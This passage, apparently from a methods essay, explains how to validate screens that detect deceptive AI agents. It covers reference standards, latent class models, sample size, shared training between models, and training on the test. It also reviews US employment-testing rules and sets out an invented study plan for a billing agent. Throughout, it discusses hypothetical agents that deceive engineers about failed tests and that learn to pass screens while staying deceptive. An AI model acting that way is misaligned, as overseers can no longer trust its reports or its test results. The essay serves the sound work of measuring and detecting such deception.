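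A composite reference standard combines several checks by a rule that the investigator fixes in advance. The rule must leave out the test under study, which would otherwise be judged partly against its own results. Suppose a second team of engineers, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, reviews every session. If a session counts as deceptive when either team flags it, the monitor's apparent sensitivity falls to 46 percent. If both teams must flag it, the apparent sensitivity is 77 percent, close to the truth, even though this rule misses half of the deceptive sessions. When misconduct is rare, false alarms in the reference standard distort this figure more than misses do. Sending only the disagreements to the second team would take less work but would be misleading, because the review can only increase agreement between the monitor and the first team.

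When nobody knows the error rates of any check, researchers sometimes use a latent class model. This treats the truth as hidden and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the pattern of results. Three yes-or-no checks produce eight possible patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers because they must add up to the total. That is enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each check's sensitivity and specificity. Two checks would give only three independent numbers, too few to estimate five unknowns.

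The usual model assumes that once we know whether a session is deceptive, one check's result reveals nothing more about another's. The correlation between two checks is then the product of their correlations with the truth, and it follows that

check 1's correlation with the truth = √(*r*₁₂ × *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃)

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between checks 1 and 2, and so on. Suppose two AI graders and a team of engineers each correlate .60 with the truth. With independent errors, every pair correlates .36, and the formula correctly returns .60 for each. Now suppose the graders share some mistakes, so that they correlate .72 with each other and still .36 with the engineers. The formula gives .85 for each grader and .42 for the engineers. The company would conclude that the graders are twice as good as its engineers, only because they agree with each other.

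With a fourth check, the investigator can partly test the assumption. Even then, models that assume different patterns of shared error can fit the data about equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. The company should choose checks whose mistakes have separate causes and report how its estimates change as it assumes more shared error.

### How many models there are

A developer can run one model ten thousand times, but a claim that a screen tells honest models from deceptive ones depends on the number of models. Suppose a study of 25 independent models finds a correlation of .30 between screen scores and conduct. To get a 95 percent interval, the investigator converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3):

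arctanh(0.30) ± 1.96/√22 = 0.31 ± 0.42

Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62, so the screen could be worthless or very good. With an observed correlation of .30, the interval would exclude zero only if the study had at least 44 models. A study would need about 85 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. Running each model more times would reduce the noise in its scores but would not increase the number of models.

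Models are seldom independent, either. Versions built on the same base model share most of their training, and so do many models from one developer. Let *a* be the correlation between members of a family in their screen scores, and *b* the same for their conduct. With *m* models in each family, a rough guide is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*)

If the 25 models are five families of five, and *a* and *b* are both .8, the effective number is about 7. The interval then runs from −0.59 to 0.86, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

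Differences between model families and generations can also produce a correlation between screen scores and conduct that has nothing to do with honesty. Suppose capability correlates .5 with screen scores and .6 with good conduct at work. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of .5 × .6 = .30 between screen scores and conduct. Investigators should therefore check whether the screen still predicts conduct among models of similar capability, and among models of the same family.

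### Training on the test

A developer that sees a model fail a screen will want to train the model until it passes. Suppose 20 of the billing agent's 40 versions are deceptive, and the screen flags 15 of those and 4 of the honest ones. Of the 21 versions that pass, 5 (24 percent) are deceptive. The company then retrains the 19 flagged versions on the screen's own questions until they pass. This makes 6 of the 15 deceptive ones honest, but the other 9 stay deceptive and only learn the right answers. All 40 versions now pass, and 14 of them (35 percent) are deceptive. The training has reduced the number of deceptive versions from 20 to 14, but a pass is now weaker evidence of honesty. The company also can't validate the screen on these versions, because they all have the same result.

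Training on the criterion does similar damage, because the agent may learn only to avoid the lies that an AI grader catches.

Training models on both a screen and its criterion can create a validity coefficient. Suppose half of a set of model versions have trained on the screen and on the staged scenarios that serve as its criterion. Each trained version has a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and each untrained version has a 50 percent chance. Within each half, passing one test is independent of passing the other. Across all the versions, the two tests still correlate .19, but only because some versions were trained and others weren't. Anyone who publishes a validity coefficient should therefore state what the models trained on, including any public copies of the questions that may have entered their training data.

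### When a new version needs a new study

The retail chain doesn't have to repeat its validation for each applicant, since each comes from the population it studied. A new version of an agent may be like another of those applicants or like one from a different population, depending on how the developer made it. If the developer repeats the training with fresh data, the old study is still fairly good evidence. If the developer changes the base model, rewards different behavior, or trains on the screen, it has changed the process that links scores to conduct.

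American employment rules treat the question similarly. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) set no expiry date for a validity study. The employer has to consider the validation method it used and any changes in the job and the labor market when judging whether a study is still current. An employer may also use another employer's study if the workers in both places do substantially the same major tasks.

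An agent needs a new validation study when it gets new tools or authority, which change its job, or when its training method changes, which is like a change in the labor market. It also needs one if it starts recognizing tests much more often, since its scores can then stop predicting its conduct even if nothing else visibly changes. For smaller updates, the company could rerun the screen on a few planted faults and audit a random sample of real sessions. If versions with good scores deceive engineers more often than the original study predicted, the company should stop relying on that study.

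### Professional and legal standards

In the United States, three documents set out what people who validate tests should do about the criterion. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish one of them, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The current edition, from 2014, treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular use of the scores, which extends Cronbach and Meehl's approach to every test. Under the *Standards*, investigators who rely on a criterion should report how suitable it is and how well they measured it.

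The associations are revising the 2014 *Standards*. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the committee members, and the committee was still inviting input at AERA sessions in 2026. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* reports that many respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI and machine learning.

The fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) applies the *Standards* to employment. Under the *Principles*, an investigator should choose a criterion because it is relevant to the work, reliable and free from contamination, not because it is available. Most of the records described earlier for salesmen, pilots and clerks would fail at least one of those conditions.

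Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978 to enforce the ban on job discrimination. If a hiring test screens out members of one race, sex or ethnic group much more than others, the Guidelines require the employer to validate it. The criterion must represent important work behavior or results, and the employer must keep test scores from influencing any judgments used as the criterion. Lateness, absence and length of service can be used as criteria without a full job analysis if the employer shows that they matter in that job. The relationship between the test and the criterion should be statistically significant at the .05 level, but there is no minimum correlation. The Guidelines also warn employers against studying many criteria and relying on the few that gave a significant result.

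The Guidelines allow construct validity but call the effort it takes "extensive and arduous". They also require at least one criterion study, done on the employer's own jobs or, under certain conditions, elsewhere, so a network of predictions can supplement a criterion but can't replace it. A test's reputation, its name and its publisher's advertising don't count as evidence.

The Guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines' validation rules are unlawful and unconstitutional. It counted 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion study and 25 for a construct study. The office considers workplace tests presumptively job-related, so in its view an employer need only show that a test rationally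 serves a valid business purpose.

The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from its own rules but still requires federal hiring tests to be job-related and professionally developed. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and has limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC intends to rescind the Guidelines themselves, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

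The DOJ opinion did not change the statute. Rejected applicants may still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. SIOP strongly opposes rescinding the guidelines, arguing that this would expose employers to legal challenges and make those challenges harder to defend against. In a policy brief, SIOP (2025) urged the government to write a replacement at once if it did rescind the guidelines.

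Whether a test works is a separate question from what an employer must prove in court. One item that the Office of Legal Counsel considers burdensome is a full description of every criterion on which the employer collected data. Under that requirement, the retail chain that correlated its test with ten records would have to report all ten, including the nine that did not pass. If the chain no longer has to report them, it can still wrongly conclude that its test works because one record passed.

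None of these documents governs tests of how AI models behave. SIOP issued a supplement to the *Principles* in 2023, as a witness told the EEOC, but it covers using AI to assess people. A developer can still adopt most of the requirements, since meeting them takes little more than candor.

### A study plan for the billing agent's screen

The following plan is invented. The software company wants to use its disposition screen to decide whether to release a version of the billing agent for 90 days of work. It claims that a version's score predicts how often that version will deceive engineers when it has an opportunity. The company's specification defines both deception and opportunity.

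The company builds 60 agents, three on each of 20 unrelated base models, with the tools and instructions it would use in practice. If agents with the same base model correlate .5 in both scores and conduct, the 60 provide about as much information as 40 independent agents. None of the 60 has trained on the screen or on any of the criteria. An outside team runs the screen and seals the scores.

All 60 agents, including those the screen would reject, then work on real billing code. Engineers approve each change before it takes effect, so a bad agent can do little harm. Each agent continues until its tests have failed on 100 tasks, each of which is an opportunity to deceive. Engineers compare each report with the log without knowing which agent wrote it. At ten minutes each, the 6,000 reports take 1,000 hours to check. An agent that deceives 5 percent of the time will usually be caught between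 1 and 10 times in 100, and this noise will weaken the correlation somewhat.

Before anyone opens the scores, the company deposits the following table with the outside team:

| Criterion or comparison | Known defect | Prediction | Result that counts against the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of logs from real tasks (main criterion) | Misses deception that leaves no trace in the log; counts some carelessness | Correlation of at least .30 | Zero or below |
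| The same audit, within each base model | Only three agents in each group | Correlation of at least .20 | Zero or below |
| Reserved scenarios, scored by an unrelated AI grader | Agents may recognize a test | Correlation of at least .30, in realistic versions as well as crude ones | A correlation only in the crude versions |
| Separate versions with planted deception | Covers only faults that somebody chose | Flags at least 18 of 24 faults that developed under training pressure, and at most 6 of 24 honest versions | Flags 12 or fewer of the 24 faulty versions |
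| Politeness, wordiness and general ability | Ability may have a real link with honesty | Each predicts deception in the audit less well than the screen does | Any of them predicts it as well as the screen |

The company judges the screen by the log audit, so it can't pass the screen by picking the most flattering row. An observed correlation of zero or below would practically rule out a true correlation of .30. If the result falls between zero and .30, the study is inconclusive, and the company won't use the screen based on it. The company sets the passing score using agents built on 10 of the base models, then measures the screen's errors on agents built on the other 10. If it split the agents at random, agents built on the same base model would end up in both groups, and the company would underestimate the screen's errors.

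The company will publish the observed coefficients first, with any correction for unreliability beside them. It will also report every row and any change it made to the plan after the work began.

Suppose the screen correlates .34 with deception in the log audit, with an interval from .03 to .59. It flags 19 of the 24 faulty versions and 5 of the 24 honest ones, and the results for the scenarios and the comparisons with politeness, wordiness and ability match the predictions. But within base models the correlation is only .05, with an interval from −.26 to .35, while the averages for the 20 base models correlate .48. The screen can evidently detect a large difference, such as a planted fault or an unusually honest base model, but the study provides no good evidence that it can detect the smaller differences between ordinary versions of the same base model.

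The company could reasonably use the screen to help choose a base model. But it had wanted to use the screen to approve updates, which will all share a base model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20 among such versions, the company would need to test about 200 of them. At one update a month, its ordinary releases would take more than 16 years to supply that many.
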